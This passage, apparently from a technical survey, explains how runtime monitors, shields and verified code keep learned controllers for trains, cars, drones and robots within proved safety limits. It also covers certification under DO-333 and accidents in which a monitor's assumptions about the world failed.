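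All of this assumes that the probabilities in the model are right. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with an interval estimated from samples and lets an adversary choose the worst value inside it. The shield starts with a budget equal to the permitted risk. Before each step, the agent must divide the remaining budget among the possible next states so that the worst-case average does not exceed the current budget. The paper proves that every policy that follows these rules is safe and that, under some conditions on the model, an agent following them can perform almost as well as the best safe policy.

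This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because the agent now has to declare its intentions. In the coin example, it must assign its whole allowance to one room before the toss, which gives the shield the information it lacked.

In the experiments, the intervals came from between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state, with 95% confidence that all the intervals were correct. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide to build a shield. A shield that treated the estimates as exact could always be built, but it often broke the safety limit when samples were scarce. The measured safety rates come from only 15 episodes per configuration, repeated with three random seeds, so the theorem is much stronger evidence than the tests.

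In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) recompute the shield while the agent is learning. Suppose an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action as a precaution, but this may prevent the agent from ever collecting the data that would narrow the interval. An optimistic shield permits the action even though its risk may exceed the limit. Neither version keeps a record of past risk, so the agent can still reach states where no action meets the limit.

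The main difficulty for certification is how low the failure rate must be. Heck and colleagues tested limits between 1% and 20% per run, while SIL 3 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Sampling cannot establish a rate that low, for the same reason that testing could not. If an event never occurs in 20,000 samples, the 95% interval for its probability still extends to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The engineers can justify a tighter bound only if they know from the physics that the event is impossible.

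### When no shield exists

Sometimes the winning region is empty or does not include the starting state. If the tank's valve had to keep each setting for 50 seconds, opening it could add 100 litres and overflow even a nearly empty tank, while leaving it closed could let the tank run dry. No software could then guarantee that the tank obeys the rule with that valve and those demands on the water.

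In larger specifications the conflict is harder to spot. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a short sequence of environment moves that defeats every response. In its example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the shield chooses a whole number y. If x is below 2, the next y must exceed 1, and if x is 2 or more, the current y must be below x. The environment wins by playing 1 and then 2, because the shield's second number would have to be above 1 and below 2. Given such a sequence, engineers can see whether to relax the rule, fit a stronger actuator, or assume that the environment won't behave in some way and justify that assumption.

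Probabilistic shields can fail less visibly. When no action meets the limit, the shields of Brorholt and colleagues fall back on the least risky actions available, as do those in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026). This is sensible, but the system keeps running without the guarantee, so a safety case has to account for how often this can happen.

The other obstacle is the size of the model. A model of one train on a 10 km line, with positions to the nearest metre and speeds up to 50 m/s in steps of 0.1 m/s, has about 5 million states, and a model of two such trains has about 25 trillion. Pranger and Könighofer keep models small by dropping every feature that does not affect the safety rule. Their software connects the resulting shields to standard learning tools, but building the model still takes considerable expertise. The theorem-proved guard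 for the train avoids the size problem because it is a formula rather than a list of states.

### Barrier functions for continuous motion

Control engineers have their own form of invariant for continuous systems, the control barrier function. It assigns a number h to every state and meets three conditions:

- In every starting state, h is at least 0.
- In every unsafe state, h is negative.
- Wherever h is at least 0, the controller keeps h′ + α(h) ≥ 0, where h′ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

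The third condition lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches 0, so that it never becomes negative.

For the train, the earlier invariant gives h = e − x − v²/2B, the distance that would be left after braking to a stop. When the train accelerates at rate A, h falls at v(1 + A/B) metres per second, which is 45 m/s at a speed of 30 m/s. If α(h) is h per second, the train may accelerate only when h is at least 45 m, which means that at least 495 m must remain before e. The guard in the previous section required slightly more, 495.4 m, because it allows for a full second between decisions, while the barrier condition assumes a controller that can react at every instant.

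Finding h by hand is hard for complicated machines, so researchers train a neural network, called a neural certificate, to compute it, usually together with the controller. Training steers the network toward meeting the three conditions but doesn't guarantee that it meets them, so a verifier has to check. If the verifier uses a grid with 100 points along each axis, it has to check 100 points in one dimension and 10¹² in six.

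One response is to check the certificate only at the states the system visits. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, did this for systems whose equations are unknown. Their monitor warns when a certificate condition fails or when it predicts that one soon will, and they retrain the networks on the states that caused warnings. This improves the controller, but without a model it provides no guarantees.

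Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, do assume a model, and their guarantee covers a limited time ahead. At each step, the monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a fixed horizon, given the known limits on its control inputs. If that region includes no unsafe state, the monitor does nothing more. Otherwise, it finds the part of the certificate's boundary (where h = 0) between the current state and the unsafe states, and checks the certificate's conditions there. The certificate is a ReLU network, so it is linear within each small cell of the state space, and each check reduces to a few linear inequalities. If a check fails, the fallback controller takes over. They prove that the failure is detected early enough for the fallback to act, provided that each check finishes before the next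 observation and that the horizon covers the time the fallback needs.

The case study is a satellite approaching another in orbit, with six state variables and a control decision every 100 ms. An exhaustive verifier took 50 seconds to verify the smallest certificate, a network with two layers of 8 neurons, and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. It timed out after two hours on a network with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor took less than 16 ms per step on average for every network, even with a 20-second lookahead.

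For a faulty certificate with 16 layers, extending the monitor's horizon from 4 to 20 seconds increased the number of runs with a warning from 5 to 181 out of 323. These warnings indicate flaws in the certificate, not necessarily that the satellite was about to leave its safe region. The 16 ms figure is an average, but the theorem holds only if every check finishes in time. Henzinger and colleagues note that checks take more computation near the boundary of the certified region, where a late answer would do the most harm.

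### Checking a car's plans as it drives

Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that each planned trajectory should be verified during the drive, because a car in traffic faces too many different situations for a shield to be computed beforehand. A plan is safe if, at every moment, the space the car will occupy doesn't overlap with the space any other road user could occupy by then. This criterion comes from *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* by Althoff and Dolan (2014), who tried the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

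The second space grows quickly. If a car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s², it will be between 6 and 11.5 m further on after one second. After three seconds, it could have stopped after 6 m or travelled as far as 43.5 m. The upper figure drops to 39 m if the car obeys a speed limit of 50 km/h. Assuming that other cars follow traffic rules therefore makes the sets smaller and leaves more room to drive.

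*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) builds this into its definition of safety. A car is "legally safe" if it never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The software checks the trajectory proposed by an existing planner against the predicted sets and supplies a fallback manoeuvre for critical situations. Like the train's driver, the planner can be a learned component or anything else.

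They tested the method on critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic. The car carried out only safe trajectories, even with a planner that ignored other road users, which is a severe test of the safety layer. In the Technical University of Munich press release *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, Althoff adds that the layer did not make the car drive any worse in simulations. Independent trials would be better evidence of this, because planning for everything that others may legally do can easily make a car overcautious.

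Computing time grows with traffic because each road user adds another set to predict. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, deal with this by computing a coarse, pessimistic answer first and refining it while time allows. If time runs out, the car still has a safe answer, though it may be more cautious than necessary. The car may therefore hesitate at a busy junction, but it is not forced to act on an unchecked plan.

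## How is the running code shown to match the proved rule?

The theorem about the train concerns a formula, but the train's computer runs machine code, which can give different results even if the program looks like a faithful copy of the formula. For example, the guard squares the train's speed. Suppose a programmer stores speeds as 32-bit integers in millimetres per second. The square of 50 m/s in these units is 2.5 billion, but the largest number that fits is 2,147,483,647. On most processors the result wraps round to about −1.8 billion. The monitor then calculates a braking distance of −897 m and lets the train accelerate when it should brake.

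*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* points out that ModelPlex monitors are correct conditions on real numbers, which a computer cannot evaluate without error. The program must also run on time. The guard allows acceleration at 30 m/s with 495.4 m left only because another decision will follow within a second. If the program takes 1.5 seconds, the train will stop about 23 m past e. A program that reads beyond the end of an array may use the wrong numbers or crash, and a crashed monitor cannot block anything. Compilers, which translate the program into machine instructions, also have bugs.

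Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, use "verification" to mean showing that the running code matches the proved rule, and "validation" to mean checking that the monitor enforces the property its designers intended. Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues, in *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, address validation by adding "assume" and "assert" statements to Lola, a monitoring language, so that designers can prove a monitor's specification correct. A safety monitor needs both, because its code can match a rule that is itself wrong.

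### Three routes from rule to code

One approach is to verify the compiler. This means proving, usually in an interactive theorem prover, that for every program the compiler accepts, the compiled code behaves as the source code specifies. Compilers verified this way include CompCert for C, CakeML for a dialect of ML, and Vélus for Lustre, a language for control software. The proof applies to every monitor later compiled with the verified compiler, but such projects have tended to take several people several years.

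With proof-carrying code, the compiler annotates its output with statements of what holds before and after each piece of the program, and an independent checker confirms them. The compiler does not have to be free of bugs, because the checker will reject bad output. Researchers took a similar approach for Copilot, NASA's monitoring language, generating C code with such statements and proving them with the Frama-C analyser, though they sometimes had to edit the statements by hand.

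Translation validation uses an unmodified compiler. After each compilation, a tool tries to prove that the output matches its source. Each proof covers only one monitor, so engineers have to repeat it after every change, which takes little effort if the tool works automatically.

### CopilotVerifier

Scott and colleagues took the third route. A Copilot program describes streams, which are endless sequences of values such as successive sensor readings. When a condition on the streams becomes true, the program calls a trigger function that the engineers supply, for example to raise an alarm or start a fallback controller. Copilot compiles the program into C code that needs only a fixed amount of memory. CopilotVerifier then tries to prove that the C code does the same thing as the Copilot program.

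The running example is a thermostat. It receives the temperature as a number from 0 to 255, converts it to a value between −50°C and 100°C, and averages the last five readings. It turns the heating on when the average is below 18°C and off when it is above 21°C. In Copilot, the readings form an infinite stream that begins with five values of 19.5°C. In C, they are stored in an array of five numbers, and an index marks the oldest. The `step` function checks the average, overwrites the oldest reading with the newest and advances the index. If the first input is 150 (38.2°C), the average rises to 23.2°C and both programs should turn the heating off. If the next is 95 (5.9°C), the average falls to 20.5°C and neither should switch it on or off.

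To show that the two always agree, the verifier uses a bisimulation, a relation that pairs the states of one program with the states of the other. Two thermostat states correspond if the five array entries, read from the index onwards, equal the five current values of the stream. The verifier has to prove three things:

- The starting states correspond.
- If the states correspond before a step, they correspond after it, whatever the new reading.
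- During the step, both programs call the same trigger functions with the same arguments.

This is the kind of induction that proved the train's guard, with the correspondence as the invariant.

The verifier runs a single step of each program on symbols that stand for arbitrary numbers, which gives a formula for each result. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula, then looks for a case in which the results differ. If the solver proves there is none, the goal holds for all inputs. The thermostat produces 5 goals for the starting states and 44 for the step, of which 10 are about matching values, 30 about keeping array accesses within bounds, and 4 about triggers.

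The verifier also checks for operations with undefined results in C, such as signed integer overflow. In its strict mode, it would reject the squared speed in the example above unless the designers stated a limit on the speed. In its other mode, it proves that the C code fails on exactly the inputs for which the Copilot program has no defined result.

Developing the tool on Copilot's own test suite uncovered bugs in a compiler that NASA already used. Scott and colleagues list eight, including unsafe memory accesses, faulty C code and mismatches between what a specification meant and what the C code did. For example, the signum function should return 0 for an input of 0, but the generated C code returned 1. A monitor that used signum to decide whether two aircraft were approaching each other could have misjudged a pair at constant distance. Copilot's developers have fixed all eight bugs. They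 were already testing the compiler with random inputs, but Scott and colleagues think this would probably have missed some of the memory bugs.

### Results in flight software, and the limits of the proof

The first of two aerospace case studies is a monitor for drones that must stay "well clear" of other aircraft. It uses relative position and velocity to calculate when and how closely the two aircraft will pass, and it reports a violation if both the horizontal and the vertical separation are too small. The monitor keeps no history, so the only substantial proof goal is that the C code reports a violation exactly when the Copilot version does. The solver proved this in under a second.

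The second monitor flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. It warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. The proof covered only the translation to C. Randomised tests and measurements provided the evidence that the monitor would stay within its time and memory limits.

The project took just under a year, and the verifier has 1,854 lines of code. Scott and colleagues accepted several limitations to reduce the work, and the most important concerns floating-point arithmetic. By default, the solver assumes only that the same operation on the same inputs gives the same result. The verifier can therefore prove that the C code performs the same floating-point operations as the Copilot program in the same order, but the proof doesn't cover rounding errors. The well-clear monitor uses floating-point numbers throughout, so its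 proof doesn't rule out a rounding error that puts an aircraft on the wrong side of a threshold.

This treatment also causes false alarms. If the thermostat's conversion factor appears in Copilot as 150 divided by 255, the C compiler computes the quotient in advance, the two formulas no longer look alike, and the proof fails although the code is right. The designer then has to rewrite the program. The same happens with some safe array accesses that the tool cannot prove safe by itself, and small changes to a formula can make a solver run arbitrarily long. These failures create extra work but do not endanger anyone.

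Optimisation is a more serious concern for certification. The verifier analyses code that the Clang compiler produced without optimisation. If engineers compile the flight version with optimisation, they rely on Clang to preserve the code's behaviour. Compiling with CompCert would remove this assumption, but CompCert did not support many of the processors that Copilot's users needed. It has since added support for some, and the team plans to try it again.

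### VeriPhy: from the equations of motion to machine code

VeriPhy, a system by Bohrer and colleagues, generates machine code for ARM or x64 processors from a proved model in differential dynamic logic, using a verified compiler. It combines the ModelPlex monitors and the fallback controller into one program, called a sandbox, which runs the untrusted controller.

VeriPhy stores every quantity as two 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound on the true value, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. If the bounds on the distance the train's guard requires are 495.3 and 495.5 m, and 495.4 m remain, the result is unknown and the sandbox brakes. An overflow sets the bound to infinity instead of wrapping round, so the train at 50 m/s would brake as well. Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that if a formula is true in interval arithmetic, it is also true of the real numbers.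 They then proved in HOL4 that a CakeML program implements the sandbox, and the verified CakeML compiler preserves that program's behaviour in machine code. A separate checker, itself proved correct, rechecks the safety proof for their example in 6.5 seconds.

That example is a small robot that must not hit obstacles, with a top speed of 25 cm/s. It may keep driving only if it is at least 5.5 cm from the obstacle, which is the distance it would cover at top speed in the longest control cycle (220 ms). One of the two controllers tested was designed to jump to full speed near the obstacle. The sandbox overrode it, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm short of the obstacle. Control cycles took 180 to 220 ms, most of it spent on the distance sensor's Python driver, so the checks added little. 32-bit integers had more than enough range, since the largest distance, in micrometres, needed only 20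 bits.

The final theorem allows for endings other than a normal stop. If the readings no longer fit the model of the robot's motion, the loop ends and passes control to unverified recovery code. The program may also run out of memory and exit. A vehicle therefore needs a safe default in hardware, such as brakes that engage without power. The project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes later work that makes execution more robust and supports a wider range of models.

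### A verified monitor for rules about time

Some safety rules concern the order and timing of events, for example that every brake command must be followed by a confirmation from the same train within two seconds. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that a general monitoring algorithm gives correct answers for a large class of such rules, so each rule in that class doesn't need its own proof. The definitions and proofs took about 3,000 lines, and Isabelle generated a working program from the definitions.

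On one non-trivial formula, the verified monitor handled about 4,000 events a second, compared with 23,000 for MonPoly, the unverified tool whose algorithm it follows. Schneider and colleagues also used the verified monitor to check MonPoly. They ran both on thousands of random formulas and event logs and found two errors in MonPoly, one of them in a heavily optimised part of its code. *VeriMon*, by Basin, Dardinier and colleagues, describes how the verified monitor has developed since.

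This kind of monitor is better suited to raising alarms than to blocking commands. If the confirmation has two seconds to arrive, the monitor cannot report it missing until the two seconds are over.

The proof also covers less of the path to running code than VeriPhy's, leaving Isabelle's code generator, the parsers borrowed from MonPoly and about 130 lines of connecting code unverified. Hupel and Nipkow (2018) offer a verified alternative to the code generator in *A Verified Compiler from Isabelle/HOL to CakeML*. In *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Herasimau, Huerta y Munive and colleagues (2024) instead have the monitor supply a proof with each verdict and use a small verified program to check it, so the monitor itself can remain unverified.

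### Running the model itself

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues run the monitor's model directly instead of generating code from it. The model is a set of if-then rules in the modelling language Asmeta, and a simulator executes it while a neural network drives a car on a simulated highway. One rule brakes if the gap to the car in front is below a safe distance. The formula for that distance is the left-hand side of the train's guard, with the train's position removed and the braking distance of the car in front subtracted. Other rules speed the car up when the gap is large, or move it to a free right-hand lane.

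The tests used agents trained to drive well and agents trained to crash, which made one or two decisions a second. Each run lasted up to 100 simulated seconds.

| Agent and road | Crashes without the monitor | Crashes with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to drive well, one lane | 0 of 100 runs | 0 of 300 runs |
| Trained to drive well, three lanes | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Trained to crash, one lane | 100 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
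| Trained to crash, three lanes | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

The one remaining crash happened because the simulator reported only the four closest vehicles ahead, which hid the car in the monitored car's own lane until it was too late. The crash occurred at one decision per second and did not recur at two per second, even in 50 extra runs.

These good results come from tests, not from a safety proof. A model checker proved only that the rules select the specified action, such as "slower" whenever the gap is at or below the safe distance. It did not prove that braking at that distance prevents a collision, which is what the theorem about the train establishes. The monitor added at most 6.07 seconds on average to a run of about 200 decisions, or roughly 30 ms per decision. Each decision involves a web request to the simulator, which is acceptable in an experiment but gives no guaranteed response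 time.

### What engineers still have to trust

| System | What runs | What the proof covers | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopilotVerifier | C code compiled by Clang | The C code matches the Copilot program | Clang, the tool's models of C and Copilot, the solver, the trigger functions |
| VeriPhy | Machine code from CakeML | The machine code keeps to the proved model | The cores of two provers, the arithmetic solver, a parser, definitions translated by hand between provers, the drivers |
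| Verified temporal-logic monitor | A program generated by Isabelle | The algorithm gives correct verdicts | The code generator, the parsers, the connecting code |
| Asmeta monitor | The model, in a simulator | The rules select the specified action | The simulator, the web link, the Python code, the safety of the rules |

All four also depend on a processor that executes instructions as documented and a scheduler that runs the monitor on time. VeriPhy checks the length of each cycle at run time, but it detects a late cycle only after the delay. Guaranteeing in advance that cycles will finish on time requires a separate analysis of the longest possible execution time on the actual processor. If the neural network shares a computer with the monitor, something must also stop the network from overwriting the monitor's memory. Bohrer and colleagues assume this protection is in place.

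The code that connects a monitor to sensors and actuators is particularly suspect because engineers rewrite it for each vehicle. The robot's monitor takes distances in micrometres. If a sensor driver supplied them in another unit, every comparison could be wrong even though the theorems in the chain all still held.

### How DO-333 and tool qualification treat such proofs

In civil aviation, DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software, and its 2011 supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with proofs. To do so, they must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning and a method that cannot prove a false property, and they must state and justify every assumption. A proof about source code counts as evidence about the compiled program only if they also show that compilation preserves the proved property. They must always do some testing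 on the real hardware.

Under a companion document, DO-330, a tool must also be qualified if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. The effort depends on the harm an error in the tool could do. A code generator can insert a fault into the aircraft's software, so for functions at the highest design assurance level, DAL A, it must meet the strictest tool level, TQL-1. A verification tool can only miss a fault, so it needs TQL-5, the least strict, or TQL-4 if developers also use its results to justify omitting other steps.

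This difference favours translation validation. Developers who check every output of Copilot's compiler with CopilotVerifier could argue that only the verifier needs qualification, at one of the two lowest levels. They would still have to account for Clang, for instance by testing the final machine code.

An auditor must also be able to follow the proof, but solver queries are hard to read. CopilotVerifier can therefore print each goal with a plain description of what it demonstrates, and engineers can link the goals to the safety claim in a diagram. Scott and colleagues say that there are few examples of formal methods succeeding in safety-critical practice, and they are still working on a form of evidence that auditors will accept. They develop the verifier under NASA's Class D rules for research software. Code generated by Copilot has already supported missions in the more critical Class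 C, and they consider the verifier essential to justifying that use.

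## What does the proof assume about the world?

A proved guard running in verified code keeps the train short of e only while six assumptions about the world hold. In each row of the table below, one assumption fails and the other five hold. The train is again travelling at 30 m/s with 495.4 m left, and the monitor lets it accelerate.

| Assumption | How it fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The plant model is right | The brakes deliver 0.8 m/s² instead of 1 | The train stops 116 m past e |
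| Sensor readings lie within stated bounds | The speedometer shows 30 m/s when the true speed is 31 | It stops 32 m past e |
| The monitor runs on time | The computer misses one decision, so the train accelerates for 2 s | It stops 46 m past e |
| The fallback controller works from every state in which it is called | The brakes take 2 s to engage | It stops 61 m past e |
| A safe state exists | The train stops before e, in a tunnel that is on fire | The train obeys the rule and the passengers are in danger |
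| The specified property is the one that matters | The signalling system places e beyond a collapsed bridge | The train obeys the rule and falls |

In the last two rows x ≤ e stays true throughout, so no check of the proof or the code would find anything wrong.

### Brakes that are weaker than the model

After the permitted second of acceleration, the train is travelling at 30.5 m/s with 465.1 m left, just enough to stop if it brakes at 1 m/s². If the brakes deliver only 0.8 m/s², stopping takes 30.5²/(2 × 0.8) = 581.4 m. The train passes e at about 49 km/h and stops 116 m beyond it, although the monitor evaluated the guard correctly every time.

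A train with a human driver overran in much the same way near Talerddig in Wales on 21 October 2024. According to the interim report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2025), the on-board signalling system commanded emergency braking about 500 m before the authorised stopping point, but the train passed that point at about 54 km/h and collided with an oncoming train. The final report, RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026), attributes the accident to low adhesion between wheels and rails, which was not exceptional there for October, and to two sanding systems that dispensed no sand. The investigators also found that the signalling system's design, which assumed predictable braking whatever the state of the rails, may not have matched how trains on the route actually braked.

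Adhesion varies enough to matter for any such proof. An earlier accident report, RAIB (2007), gives friction coefficients of at least 0.20 on dry rails, as low as 0.10 in wet weather, and below 0.03 in severe conditions. Braking at 1.2 m/s² needs a coefficient of at least 0.12, and braking at 0.3 m/s² needs at least 0.03. The model train brakes at 1 m/s², which needs about 0.10, so rain alone can leave it with no margin.

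Designers can instead prove the guard for a lower braking rate. At 0.8 m/s² the guard would require 611.7 m instead of 495.4 m, and at 0.3 m/s² about 1,580 m. The train would have to keep these distances on dry days too, and even 1,580 m would not be enough on the most slippery rails. An overly cautious guard can also make the wider system unsafe, as Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) note in safety-argument templates written for Britain's defence laboratory. For example, a car that brakes hard for no visible reason may be hit from behind.

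A proof can allow for variation without fixing a worst-case value in advance. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) verified a guard for a car that follows another on a single-lane road. The following car's reaction time and braking may vary during the trip, provided that it always reacts within T seconds and can always brake at some guaranteed minimum rate. The proof holds for any values of these limits, but someone still has to justify the values for a particular car. The proof also assumes a limit on how hard the car in front can brake, but that car would stop faster than any brakes allow if it hit a stationary lorry.

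### Checking the assumptions during operation

ModelPlex's plant-model check compares each movement with the model, but it cannot test the brakes until the train uses them. While the train accelerates, every reading fits the model. One second into braking, the speed should be 29.5 m/s but is 29.7 m/s, so the monitor reports a mismatch. It responds by braking, but the train is already braking. To stop before e at 0.8 m/s², the train would have needed to start braking from 30 m/s with at least 562.5 m left.

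A useful check therefore has to measure the brakes or the rails earlier, for example by applying the brakes briefly on the approach. Trains that have recently passed could also supply data. In ORR (2025), Britain's rail regulator reproduces a recommendation that Network Rail, which runs the tracks, research real-time indicators of adhesion, including on-train data recorders and wheel-slide protection activity. This is still a research task, so a designer cannot yet assume such data will be available.

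*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying five things for each check: the assumption, the signal and how often it arrives, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. For the train's brakes, the deadline is the point 562.5 m before e. It also recommends watching for gradual decline. If a monitor intervenes more often each month, safety margins may be shrinking even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

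Prebet and colleagues found that a model check can be hard to satisfy even in simulation. Their proof assumed that the command "brake" slows the car, but in the simulator configuration supplied with their case study, the command lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore accelerate to 15 m/s on the command "brake". They trained a new network that controlled acceleration directly.

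In early experiments by Prebet and colleagues, the simulator also differed so much from the proved model that a full model check would have switched off their shield in most situations. They relaxed the check to test only whether the current state satisfies the invariant. This kept the shield running, but the check no longer confirms that the cars move as the theorem requires. Designers who face frequent alarms on a real road will be tempted to relax their checks too, and an assessor should ask what each relaxation removed from the argument.

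### When the fallback depends on the same assumption

In the braking example, a wrong value for B defeats both the guard and the fallback, because the guard uses B to decide whether acceleration is safe and the fallback relies on B to stop in time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines controlled by AI, warns that shared sensing, model or timing failures can invalidate both the permission to act and the fallback.

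Sensor processing is a common place for such a fault. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) cites the October 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, where the aircraft's software used a poor method for rejecting spikes in readings of the angle between wing and airflow. A monitor that received the same processed readings would have checked the aircraft's behaviour against the same false angle. It is even harder to state a bound on sensor error when a neural network produces the readings from images.

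A fallback can also be unavailable for reasons unrelated to the guard. In *Physical AI*, a robot carrying a mug has to stop when someone enters its path. It can put the mug down only if a suitable surface is within reach. Engineers usually write a separate fallback for each system, though Feng and colleagues show that a solver can find an action that satisfies the guard whenever one exists. The solver must still finish in time, and the action must work on the real machine.

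The proof also covers only runs that start in a state from which the fallback can succeed. Prebet and colleagues exclude starting states in which a crash is already unavoidable. Their single-lane model has no other car that could cut in. On a motorway, another driver can pull in a few metres ahead and put the monitored car in such a state.

Some machines have no safe state to fall back to. An aircraft in flight, for example, can't stop and wait as a train usually can. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a monitor which shuts off a faulty subsystem turns a malfunction into a loss of function. The loss may itself be dangerous, so some larger system has to compensate for it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls on designers to report the states in which the machine can stop, along with the monitor's maximum delay and the sensors it depends on. An assessor can then compare the states in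 which the monitor might intervene with those in which stopping helps.

### The fuel warning that never appeared

On 8 February 2005, one engine of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London ran out of fuel, although the aircraft was carrying enough to finish the flight. *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (2007), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, explains how this happened. Two computers manage the fuel, and the one with the higher health rating acts as master. The master moves fuel from other tanks into four inner tanks, each of which feeds one engine. At 19:34 the master lost its ability to operate the pumps and valves and to send warnings. It remained master, probably because the other computer had an even lower health rating.

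Engine 1 stopped at 03:28, almost eight hours later, and engine 4 began to lose power within minutes. The crew opened valves connecting the tanks, which restored engine 4, and landed in Amsterdam on three engines. They had looked at the fuel display six times during the flight. The total was correct, and nothing required them to check how the fuel was distributed.

A separate device, the fuel data concentrator, produced its own low-fuel signal when the tank for engine 1 held between 704 and 840 kg. The tank's final 1,000 kg lasted about half an hour, so this signal could have given the crew more than 20 minutes' warning. But the flight warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, and one of them was still sending data. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had more sensor data and could estimate the level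 more accurately.

Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should have checked the distribution of fuel instead of waiting for a low level. According to the investigators' figures, the tank for engine 1 fell below its normal minimum of 17,200 kg at 19:41, while 5,312 kg remained unused in the centre tank. An alarm at that moment would have come 7 hours and 47 minutes before the engine stopped.

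However, the aircraft already had a warning for this condition, and the master fuel computer was responsible for sending it. A better property would have helped only if a separate device had checked it and could always raise the alarm. The AAIB recommended that the backup low-fuel signal always trigger a warning, and Airbus added direct wiring and new software to make this possible. At the time, European rules required an independent low-fuel warning on small aeroplanes and helicopters but not on large airliners.

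### The monitor that blanked the displays

The monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 did what its designers had specified. On 12 May 1997, the Airbus A300 stalled near West Palm Beach, Florida, rolled steeply left and right, and lost more than 3,000 feet. During the upset, the main flight displays went blank for two or three seconds, leaving the pilots with only the standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude. One passenger was seriously injured.

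The American accident investigator's *Safety Recommendation* (NTSB, 1998) traces the loss to a check for unreliable data. If the measured roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees per second, the display computers reset and tested themselves. The designers had treated such a rapid roll as a sign of bad data, but the aircraft was in fact rolling that fast. The NTSB recommended that Airbus change the software to prevent such resets during an upset.

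A formal proof would have confirmed that the monitor triggered a reset whenever the rate exceeded 40 degrees per second, but not that this happens when pilots need their displays most. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that anyone could have built a much better monitor from the information available to that subsystem. They suggest changing the design, for instance by adding checksums to the data. A checksum can detect whether a message was corrupted on its way to the display without anyone deciding how fast an aircraft can roll.

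### Choosing what to monitor

Littlewood and Rushby advise taking properties from the claims and assumptions in the safety case rather than from the monitored component's requirements document, because critical software usually meets its component requirements and the faults are often in the requirements themselves. For the train, the safety case would claim that the train will not meet another train or an obstacle, and x ≤ e only stands in for that claim.

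A monitor can be correct even if the property it checks is a poor sign of danger. A proof can settle whether the code detects a roll rate above 40 degrees per second. How well that rate indicates bad data varies with the situation, so designers have to estimate it from evidence, as they would reliability. The acceptable error rate depends on the response to an alarm. A false fuel warning makes the crew run an unnecessary checklist, whereas a false data alarm in a stall leaves them without their instruments.

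Littlewood and Rushby's advice is convincing because it addresses failures that would remain even with better physics and faster checks. But a monitor can only detect that a claim stated in the safety case has become false. If nobody thought of a hazard when writing the safety case, there is no claim about it to monitor.

### Specifications drafted by language models

Experts need time to write these properties as formulas, and researchers have recently proposed having a language model write the first draft. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) describes work by Cohen and Peled in which a model turns plain English into a monitor through repeated prompting and checking. A clear link from each requirement to its monitor could also help certification. But Ferrando insists that engineers cannot accept the drafts without checking them, since a subtle flaw could undermine the guarantee the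 monitor should provide.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a loop in which a foundation model writes a draft, an independent tool checks it, and the model corrects any errors. This works well when the tool has something exact to compare the draft with, as CopilotVerifier does when it compares C code with a Copilot program. A requirement written in English is not exact enough for such a comparison. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a specification can be internally consistent and still miss the intended requirement.

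Suppose a model translates "the train must stop before the end of its authority" as "whenever v = 0, x ≤ e". A train that runs past the end of its authority and never stops satisfies this formula, even though the formula is consistent and a prover can verify controllers against it.

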